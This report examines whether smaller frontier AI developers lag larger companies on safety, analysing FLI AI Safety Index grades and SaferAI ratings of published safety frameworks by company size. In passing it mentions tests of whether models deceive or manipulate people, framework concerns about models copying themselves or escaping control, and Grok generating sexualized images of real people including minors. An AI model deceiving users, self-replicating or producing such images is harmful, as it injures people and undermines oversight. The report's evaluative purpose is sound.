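# Do smaller frontier AI developers lag the largest companies on safety?

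## Deciding which developers count as smaller

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Some belong to technology conglomerates, such as Google DeepMind (Alphabet) and Alibaba Cloud (the Chinese retail and technology group Alibaba). OpenAI and Anthropic began as startups and are now among the most valuable companies in the world. Others, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, train models with a small fraction of the money. It matters whether these smaller companies take less care, because a model that helps someone make a weapon or break into a power grid does the same damage whoever trained it.

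Whether smaller developers lag on safety depends heavily on which ones count as small. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives nine developers an overall score from 0 to 4.3. Five of them are stand-alone companies that began as AI startups: Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. They average 1.32, slightly ahead of the 1.21 average for the four developers inside larger groups (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and Elon Musk's xAI). But Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer small in any ordinary sense, and without them the startup average drops to 0.56, less than half the average for the developers inside larger groups.

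### What counts as evidence

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it then does. A model card is a document that describes what a particular model can do, how the developer tested it, and where it falls short. Developers often call the longer ones system cards. Pre-deployment testing here means testing by outsiders, mainly government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, before a model's public release.

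A company can publish a good safety framework and then ignore it. Model cards and outside tests are evidence of what the company does in practice, provided they contain enough detail for someone else to check. None of these establishes whether the released model resists misuse. Testing that requires attacking the model and counting how often its safeguards fail. These safeguards include the refusal training, filters and monitors that should stop it from giving dangerous help.

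The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies' published frameworks separately from their practices and results. One of its six domains covers the frameworks. Another, on risk assessment, looks at "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", and a third, on current harms, covers outcomes such as scores on safety benchmarks. Meta ranks above Z.ai on frameworks but below it on current harms. Meta got a C- for its published framework and a D- on current harms, while Z.ai, which has no published framework, got a D- for frameworks and a C- on current harms. The current harms domain also covers watermarking, user privacy and military work, so it is a rough measure of results.

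Size also distorts the evidence, because a company with a handful of policy staff will probably publish less than one with a hundred, even if both do the same safety work. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. This biases the results toward finding that small companies are worse, especially when the evidence comes from written documents.

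### Yardsticks for size

Revenue is the obvious measure of a developer's size, and some laws on frontier AI use it. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion on a similar measure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Cohere's annual recurring revenue is $240 million, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. OpenAI's revenue is thus about 200 times Cohere's, a gap too large for any plausible accounting error to explain.

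Revenue is much less useful for ranking companies that are close together. At the start of October, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearing $70 billion. A week later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. Run rates also exceed a fast-growing company's actual sales over the past year. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in more than $6.6 million per employee over the 12 months to September 30, when it had about 5,300 staff. If the company divided by its headcount at the end of that period, its actual sales were about $35 billion, well under half the October run rate.

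One reason to measure size by headcount is that safety work needs people. Headcount also shows how quickly a company can move from one size class to another. Anthropic, which had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, grew more than fivefold in 21 months. Headcount is harder to use for conglomerates. Alphabet employs many people whose work has nothing to do with AI models, and there is no agreed way to decide which employees to count.

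The main advantage of investors' valuations is that they are available for most of these companies, but they measure hopes about future profit more than present resources. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its share price of $83 in November 2026, as Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in October. Mistral was valued at just over €21 billion in its September 2026 funding round, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. For Cohere, the nearest figure is about $20 billion, which Deutscher (2026) gives in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* for its planned merger with a German AI company. Valuations of the same company can also differ. A week before Anthropic priced its shares, EconoTimes reported a target valuation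 of $1.02 trillion, at a range of $70 to $78 per share. The higher final price cannot explain such a large gap, so the two figures probably count different sets of shares.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, ought to be the best measure because it tracks capability more closely than sales do, and capability is what makes a model dangerous. But developers seldom publish it, and spending is a poor substitute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that presumably covers running models for customers as well as training them. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, put $16.4 billion of capital spending into its AI business in the third quarter alone (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026), but it leases some of its computing capacity to its rivals Anthropic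 and Google (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Spending can still distinguish a big developer from a small one. Mistral's entire September funding round, €3 billion, would have covered less than half of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of the year.

The last factor is whether the developer has a corporate parent. A developer inside a large group can draw on the group's lawyers, security engineers and cash, and it can lose money for years without closing, though it may have to compete with other divisions for these resources. Samsung led Mistral's latest funding round, and Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is to invest €500 million in the merged Cohere and supply it with computing power. Both are investors rather than parents, because neither deal makes the AI company a division of its backer.

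### Three size classes

This report combines several measures to sort developers into three classes, because no single measure works for every company. A conglomerate developer is a frontier developer inside a much larger corporate group. A large independent developer is a company founded to build AI that has since grown very large, and only OpenAI and Anthropic qualify. A smaller developer is an AI company far below the other two classes in revenue, staff and computing power.

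| Developer | Class | Indication of size |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Conglomerate | Part of Alphabet |
| Meta | Conglomerate | AI work inside a social media group |
| Alibaba Cloud | Conglomerate | Part of Alibaba |
| xAI | Conglomerate since February 2026 | $7.56 billion revenue for SpaceX's AI segment, third quarter of 2026 |
| G42 | Conglomerate | $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, April 2024 |
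| Naver | Conglomerate | Revenue above 10 trillion won (about $7 billion), 2024 |
| Anthropic | Large independent | $81 billion run-rate revenue, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Large independent | $50 billion annualized revenue, November 2026 |
| Mistral | Smaller | Valuation above €21 billion, September 2026 |
| Cohere | Smaller | $240 million recurring revenue, reported September 2026 |
| Z.ai | Smaller | Revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million), 2024 |
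| DeepSeek | Smaller | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Smaller | Valuation of $12 billion, July 2025 |
| Reflection AI | Smaller | Valuation of $8 billion, October 2025 |

The figures for Z.ai and the two newer American labs at the bottom of the table are old for this industry, but each lab could have grown tenfold since then and still be far below OpenAI. Classifying DeepSeek as smaller depends more on judgment than on numbers. Its models have drawn more attention than those of many richer companies, but it is backed by a hedge fund rather than a conglomerate with a cloud business and a compliance department.

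xAI is the most awkward case. Musk founded it as a startup in 2023, and SpaceX took it over in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators, now lists AI products and computing infrastructure alongside the Starship rocket and the Starlink satellite network. Some outlets call the business SpaceXAI; the older name is used here throughout.

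This report classifies each company, including xAI, as it stood when it was scored. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, so xAI's failing grade in that edition counts as a conglomerate developer's. Scores from before the takeover count with the smaller developers', though xAI was an awkward fit in that group. The business that now makes up SpaceX's AI segment took in $813 million in the third quarter of 2025, far more than Cohere or Mistral but well short of OpenAI, and xAI was never short of computing power. If a finding about smaller developers disappears when xAI's early scores are removed, it should be attributed to xAI and not to smaller developers in general.

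G42 and Naver are also hard to classify by size. G42 is an Abu Dhabi group with interests in cloud computing, data centers and health care. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine along with shopping and payment services. Both have trained their own language models, and both signed the Seoul commitments, the pledge to publish a safety framework that companies made at the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The table classes them as conglomerates because of their structure, though Western readers may think of them as minor players because their models are little known abroad. A conglomerate is not necessarily one of the largest companies, since Naver's annual revenue is less than a tenth of Anthropic's current run rate. The relevant comparison for smaller developers is with Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

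The same rule on dates affects Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are large in every 2026 scorecard, but Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when it had fewer than a thousand employees. That document is therefore evidence of what a small company can do if it wants to. Anthropic also grew without acquiring a parent company. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a public benefit corporation in which a trust without a financial stake can elect most of the board.

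### Three explanations for a gap

If smaller developers do score worse, one explanation is that they lag. They adopt the same practices as the leaders, only later, because frameworks and testing teams cost money and a young company builds its product first. In that case, each smaller developer's record should improve as it grows, in roughly the order the leaders followed, and a company that lacks a framework today should have one in a year or two. The gap between the classes is a poor test of this by itself, because it can also narrow when the largest companies get worse. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds.

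A developer's lag on safety also needs to be compared with its lag in capability. If its models and safety testing both trail the leaders' by a year, it may be taking precautions at the same level of capability as the leaders did, which would be defensible given the risk. A company whose models have nearly caught up but whose testing has not is in a much worse position. A scorecard that grades every company on the same date will not distinguish between these two cases.

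A second possibility is that smaller developers differ in kind and will keep doing different things however large they get. Mistral takes roughly this view of itself. It told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Mistral sells open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and presents customers' control over their own models and data as the point of the product. Such a company cannot monitor every conversation or withdraw a model after release. If this hypothesis is right, new money should change little, and the gaps should cluster in practices that assume the developer runs the model itself, such as monitoring use, while other practices should resemble those of the largest companies.

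The open-weight business model could explain why smaller developers lack safety practices that open release prevents. It is a weak defense if they also lack practices that open release allows, such as publishing risk thresholds or letting outsiders test a model before its weights are released. Mistral, for example, has no published framework.

The remaining hypothesis is that size has no effect of its own. Smaller developers are more often Chinese or European, more often release open weights, are often younger, and are subject to different laws. Any of these differences could produce a gap that looks like an effect of size. If this hypothesis is right, companies that differ only in size should score about the same. A startup in China or the United States, for example, should score about as well as a conglomerate in the same country with similar legal duties and release policies. The best-known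 index covers only nine companies, so it contains few such pairs.

More than one of these could be true at once. A smaller developer might only be late with its framework but permanently different in how it releases models. The answer would then depend on the kind of evidence used.

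## Reading the grades of the FLI AI Safety Index

In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) AI Safety Index, smaller developers score well below both other size classes, and their average score is less than a quarter of the large independents'. How much of that gap reflects weaker safety work depends on how the institute turns evidence, or a lack of it, into grades.

### From evidence to a score

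Until June 3, 2026, the institute's staff gathered facts about each company on 37 indicators, such as whether it pays outsiders to report flaws in its models' safeguards. Most of the evidence is public: model cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and scores on standard safety tests. The indicators fall into six domains: information sharing (ten indicators), current harms (nine), risk assessment (six), safety frameworks (four), governance (four) and existential safety (four). Existential safety here means a company's preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

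The institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on April 20 to fill gaps in the public record. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing, and most of the others cover outside testing, the company's own use of its models, and its safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous survey.

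Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, who coauthored the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how to weigh the indicators within them. Written scales describe what each letter requires. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and an F means no credible assessment. The scales are the same for every company, so a startup gets no credit for doing well with few staff. This is appropriate for judging danger, but it makes the grades a poor measure of effort.

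Each letter grade converts to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Every domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighs indicators equally within each domain, a governance indicator counts two and a half times as much toward the total as an information sharing indicator. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C came from general agreement or from one A and one F.

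The published letter grades also obscure differences at the bottom of the scale. Scores appear to be rounded down, which makes anything below 0.7 an F. xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33) therefore both get an F, although xAI's score is about twice Mistral's and only 0.05 short of a D-. The index's text and tables occasionally disagree. For example, the text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the tables give it a C, which is the grade its score of 2.28 should get. The grades below follow the tables.

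### Scores by size class

| Developer | Class | Score | Grade | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large independent | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Large independent | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Conglomerate | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | Conglomerate | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Smaller | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Conglomerate | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | Conglomerate | 0.65 | F | No |
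| DeepSeek | Smaller | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Smaller | 0.33 | F | No |

The two large independents average 2.47, the four conglomerates 1.21 and the three smaller developers 0.56. The conglomerates vary widely, with Google DeepMind scoring three times as high as xAI. Without Google DeepMind, the conglomerate average falls to 0.95. Z.ai, one of the smaller developers, scores higher than two of the four conglomerates, although its lead over Alibaba Cloud is so small that one reviewer could reverse it by changing one grade.

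xAI counts as a conglomerate developer here, but much of the evidence about it predates SpaceX's takeover. Its risk management framework dates from August 2025 and the model card for its Grok 4.1 model from November 2025. Moving xAI into the smaller group would hardly change that group's average, which would be 0.58, and would raise the conglomerates' to 1.40. So the gap does not depend on where xAI goes.

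Three companies are a very small sample of smaller developers, though. None is American, and all three release the weights of their best models.

### Where the smaller developers fall behind

The next table lists the domain grades in each class, with the companies in the order of the column headings. The last column shows the conglomerates' average minus the smaller developers' average, with the letters converted back to numbers. These differences are approximate because an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

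| Domain | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | Conglomerates' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | B-, C+ | C, C-, D-, D | D-, F, F | 1.12 |
| Risk assessment | C+, C+ | C+, D+, F, D- | F, F, F | 1.08 |
| Governance | B, C | C-, D+, D-, F | F, F, F | 0.93 |
| Information sharing | B+, B- | B-, D+, D, D | D, D-, D- | 0.70 |
| Current harms | B-, C | C, D-, C-, F | C-, D-, F | 0.30 |
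| Existential safety | D+, D+ | D, F, F, F | F, F, F | 0.25 |

The three smaller developers trail on safety frameworks because none of them has published one. Alibaba Cloud has not published one either. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies got credit for signing general safety commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also got a little extra for having dedicated safety teams, but the four received no other credit. Z.ai said its team has at least ten full-time technical staff.

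For risk assessment, the institute looked for tests of whether each company's flagship model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, and whether it might deceive or manipulate people. It found none for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding security holes in real software, but presented it as a measure of ability rather than risk. The institute also found no public bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, at any of the four companies.

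No company in the index reported a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and none had independent experts check its safety evaluations. However, Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, and outside researchers had included an older Google model in one. The index records no comparable earlier trials for the smaller developers.

The gap is smallest on existential safety because all nine companies scored poorly. Six got an F, and the best grade is a D+. The reviewers put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead mainly for their safety research and their support for outside researchers. Between 2023 and May 2026, the institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and four from Alibaba Cloud. It found none from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI. A raw count favors companies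 with many researchers, but adjusting for headcount would still leave these four at zero.

Grades for information sharing differ more between the leaders and everyone else than between large and small companies. Z.ai got a D, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. DeepSeek and Mistral got a D-, and the reviewers judged Mistral the most dismissive of all nine companies about the risks of frontier AI.

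### Current harms, where the order changes

Z.ai's C- in current harms matches Alibaba Cloud's grade and is higher than Meta's and xAI's. Some strong test results support the grade. Its GLM 5.1 model scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse under government rules or company policies. That was the highest score among the eight companies with results, just ahead of OpenAI's 0.93 and well above Google DeepMind's 0.77. Z.ai did less well on HELM Safety, a collection of five tests from Stanford, scoring 0.81 while Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 0.87.

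Z.ai's grade rests on test scores, but Meta's D- rests on different evidence. The Future of Life Institute had no results for Meta's flagship model, Muse Spark, on any of its four sets of benchmarks. The reviewers instead pointed to Meta's record on child safety, including $375 million in penalties after a New Mexico jury found that it had misled consumers and endangered children. xAI's F is due in large part to its Grok chatbot, which produced sexualized images of real people, including minors, on a huge scale.

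That comparison probably makes the smaller company look better than it should. Meta's products reach far more people than Z.ai's, so they have more chances to cause harm, and journalists and prosecutors have more reason to investigate them. The only incident listed for Z.ai is a finding by a Chinese cybersecurity agency that its chatbot collected more personal information than users had authorized. Mistral's entry describes a theft of the company's source code. Missing information hurts smaller developers in most of the index but helps them in a count of incidents.

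DeepSeek and Mistral did badly in this domain because of their benchmark results. Mistral came last on all four sets, but its HELM Safety average of 0.67 is less reliable than it looks. One of the five HELM Safety tests, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to check for social bias. Google DeepMind's model scored zero on BBQ, and its published average of 0.87 is correct only if that zero is excluded. Mistral's average includes its BBQ score of 0.14. Random guessing among BBQ's three options should get about a third right, so both models may have answered in the wrong format. Without BBQ, Mistral's average would be about 0.81, close to the published figures for DeepSeek and Z.ai. Its scores of 0.47 on HarmBench, which tests resistance to prompts designed to get around safeguards, and 0.40 on AIR-Bench are still the lowest of the eight by a wide margin.

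The index also counts open weights both for and against developers. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral do badly on one current-harms indicator because anyone can retrain their models to remove the safeguards, but they do well on another, user privacy, because customers can run the models on their own computers. In the existential safety domain, the institute counts open weights as a form of access for outside researchers. The overall effect on the grades is impossible to work out because each reviewer chose their own weighting.

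### How missing information becomes a low grade

Governance is the clearest example of a domain where an F may reflect a lack of disclosure more than poor work. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, meaning whether employees can report dangers without being punished. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, and gave a 0 wherever it had no information.

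Google has not published a full whistleblowing policy, but it described its policy in the survey and averaged 5.6 on these points, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, got 0.5. It says on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and got 0.0. Much of the difference between Google's and Mistral's scores comes from what each company chose to tell the institute, though Google may well protect its employees better too.

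The reviewers disagreed about how to handle these blanks. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, although the reviewers cited documented retaliation against a whistleblower in a sexual assault case. Its whistleblowing policy scored 0.5, the same as Mistral's, so the published reasons do not explain its higher grade. A clean record at a smaller developer is weak evidence because it has fewer potential whistleblowers.

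A rough calculation shows how much hidden good practice could matter. If all three smaller developers deserved a C in governance, which counts for a sixth of the total, their average would rise by at most a third of a point, to 0.89, still below the conglomerates' 1.21. If they also deserved a C in risk assessment, their average could reach 1.23, about the same as the conglomerates' and about half the large independents' 2.47.

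Z.ai is unlikely to have done undisclosed safety work on that scale, because it told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release. Such work is harder to rule out at DeepSeek and Mistral. But a company that pays for thorough safety tests has good reason to publish at least a summary, because customers and regulators would like to see one.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in the index. Companies with more to show are also more willing to answer, so this doesn't show that answering raised their scores by much. Not answering still hurts a company's grade, because reviewers have less evidence and because answering the survey is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Only one of the three smaller developers answered, compared with two of the four conglomerates and both large independents. A 35-question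 survey is not much work even for a small company, so a shortage of staff is a poor excuse for not answering.

Z.ai seems to have gained from answering the institute's questions. It said it logs its employees' use of its models and checks for abnormal activity, and the institute lists its precautions for internal use among its strengths. However, its frankness about outside testing had no visible benefit. It got the same F in risk assessment as DeepSeek and Mistral, for which the institute found no public mention of such tests.

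The institute may also have filed one of Z.ai's answers under the wrong company. The evidence it gave reviewers on current harms lists a survey answer under Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey. The answer, about emergency drills and the ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, probably came from Z.ai, which the institute credits elsewhere with "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". If some reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud the credit, Z.ai's lead of 0.01 should have been larger.

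### The institute's limits and its politics

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. It cannot verify what companies report and assumes that official documents are truthful, which favors companies that publish a lot. It cannot grade some important practices, such as spending on securing model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, and that letting reviewers choose their own weightings makes the grades less consistent. It regards benchmark scores as a minimum because they miss harms such as chatbots encouraging self-harm.

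The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigning organization. On its home page, it uses the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and asks visitors to take action, though AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) called it a think tank. Its views affect what the index measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is how the company responds to proposed AI safety laws. Some of the reviewers are advocates too. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger called the industry's lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments published by the institute.

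The Future of Life Institute's outlook probably lowers grades across the industry, but it does not explain why smaller developers score below conglomerates. Smaller developers trail conglomerates least on existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's campaigning, so dropping that domain from the index would probably widen the gap.

The institute's politics matter more for Mistral, which complains with some justification that the index does not suit its approach. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI, so a company loses credit if its executives say those risks are exaggerated. But a difference of opinion cannot explain Mistral's weak benchmark results or why it has published no tests for dangerous capabilities.

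As of December 2, 2026, the Summer 2026 edition was the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page. The previous edition came out in December 2025, so a new one may appear soon. The current grades describe an earlier generation of models. Anthropic's grades, for example, rest largely on Claude Opus 4.7, but the company released the more capable Fable 5 in June, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

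## Comparing written safety frameworks

The three smaller developers in the Future of Life Institute's index have no safety frameworks to compare, but two outside it do: Magic, an American startup that builds coding models, and Cohere. Their frameworks allow a comparison with what large companies promise, although two is a very small sample.

### Who has published one

Sixteen companies originally signed the Seoul commitments, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists four more that joined later: Magic, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the Chinese startups 01.AI and MiniMax.

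Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table sorts all twenty by size, with Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and Samsung under conglomerates. It lists xAI separately because xAI was still a startup when it wrote its framework.

| Class | Signed | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large independent | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI | None |
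| Conglomerate | 9 | Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | IBM, Samsung |
| xAI | 1 | xAI | None |
| Smaller | 7 | Cohere, Magic | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai |
| Research institute | 1 | None | Technology Innovation Institute |

Nine of the eleven large companies had published a safety framework, compared with two of the seven smaller developers. Three of the five smaller companies without a framework are Chinese, and none of the twelve companies that published one is Chinese, so country may matter as much as size.

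IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM has summarized its existing governance practices but has not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists neither company among the twelve organizations that have published a framework or the six that still have to. Counting both as publishers would widen the gap between large and small companies.

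The list of companies without a framework has barely changed since. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had none more than two years after signing, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026.

At least one of these two would probably have published a framework by then if smaller developers were just late. Writing one doesn't take a large staff. Anthropic had fewer than a thousand employees when it wrote its first. METR offers to help companies write theirs and publishes example drafts, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. Developers that release their models openly can write one too, since Meta's framework covers models with downloadable weights. Mistral, which has since raised €3 billion, appears to have chosen not to publish one.

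### From wording to score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
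- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and which test results require it to act.
- **Risk treatment:** the security, safeguards and monitoring it promises.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company tells outsiders.

Companies score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company gets 0% if it doesn't mention the practice at all, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Saying "we may consider" a practice scores lower than saying "we will" do it. Within each dimension, the researchers give more weight to the criteria they think are more important.

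SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on model cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped these sources, partly because large companies publish more of them, which could bias the results against small companies. In that respect, their scores compare small and large companies more fairly than the Future of Life Institute's grades do.

One criterion, for example, is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance (the maximum risk it is willing to accept), at least in words, for every type of risk. Meta got 75% because it lists the outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it set a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but had no equivalent for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term, and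 got 10%.

Another criterion is a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. No company has one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI and Magic each scored 10%. The researchers also looked for a process for setting the tolerance, such as seeking outside guidance, and gave almost every company 0%. Meta's combined score for risk tolerance is the highest of the twelve companies, at only 22%.

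These criteria reward a clear definition even if it is lax. A company that said it would accept a million deaths could do well on the first criterion. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a practice and cannot tell whether the practice is good. They also cannot tell whether the company follows it. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

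### Scores by size class

SaferAI has published several rounds of ratings. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered one in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute refers to a further update in July 2026. The scores below are from the March 2026 version of the paper.

| Developer | Class | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
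| Anthropic | Large independent | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Large independent | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Conglomerate | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Conglomerate | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Conglomerate | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | Conglomerate | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
| Amazon | Conglomerate | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
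| xAI | Startup when it wrote the framework | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | Conglomerate | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | Smaller | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | Conglomerate | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | Smaller | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The median score is 18%. The two large independents average 33.5%, the seven conglomerates 18.1%, and the two smaller developers, Magic and Cohere, 9.5%. Adding xAI to the smaller developers would raise their average to 11.7%, and the three groups rank in the same order however xAI is classified.

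All of these scores are low. Even a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other eleven companies would score only 51%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because the industries it comes from have had decades to develop their methods.

Wealth alone doesn't produce a good framework. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the richest companies in the world, score about half as much as Anthropic, and Naver falls between Magic and Cohere. Small differences between scores in the table mean little. The paper's discussion lists governance scores of 42% for G42 and 39% for OpenAI, each four points higher than in its results table, perhaps because some figures come from an earlier draft. The gap between the conglomerates and the smaller developers is larger than four points, but it is based on two companies and one rater.

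That gap is widest in governance, where the conglomerates average 21% and the smaller developers 8.5%. The figures for risk identification are 14% and 9.5%. Size partly excuses the smaller developers' governance scores, because several of the criteria assume a large organization. A startup with a few dozen staff has little use for an internal audit department or a central risk office. Other governance practices cost almost nothing. For example, Anthropic scored 90% for letting staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and protecting them from retaliation, and any company could promise the same.

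Magic and Cohere got similar scores, but their frameworks are very different. METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and a schedule for testing. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all nine. Magic's includes seven, more than xAI's, Nvidia's or Naver's. Cohere's includes four, the fewest of the twelve.

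Magic's framework addresses much the same risks as the leading companies' frameworks, but in less detail. Its main concerns are cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, automated AI research, and models that copy themselves, and it gives illustrative capability levels for each. Magic promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys a frontier coding model. If it does, that would fit the idea that smaller developers adopt the same practices as the largest companies, but later.

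### G42 and its adviser

SaferAI helped write the framework that earned G42 third place, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose. The raters may have scored their own organization's work leniently. Even if they did not, SaferAI's advice probably reflected the same ideas about risk management as its scoring criteria.

Some of G42's lead comes from specific promises that outsiders can check. It is the only one of the twelve companies with a formal management committee for AI risk, and it commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can regrade G42 themselves. Excluding G42 lowers the conglomerates' average to 17.2% and leaves the median at 18%.

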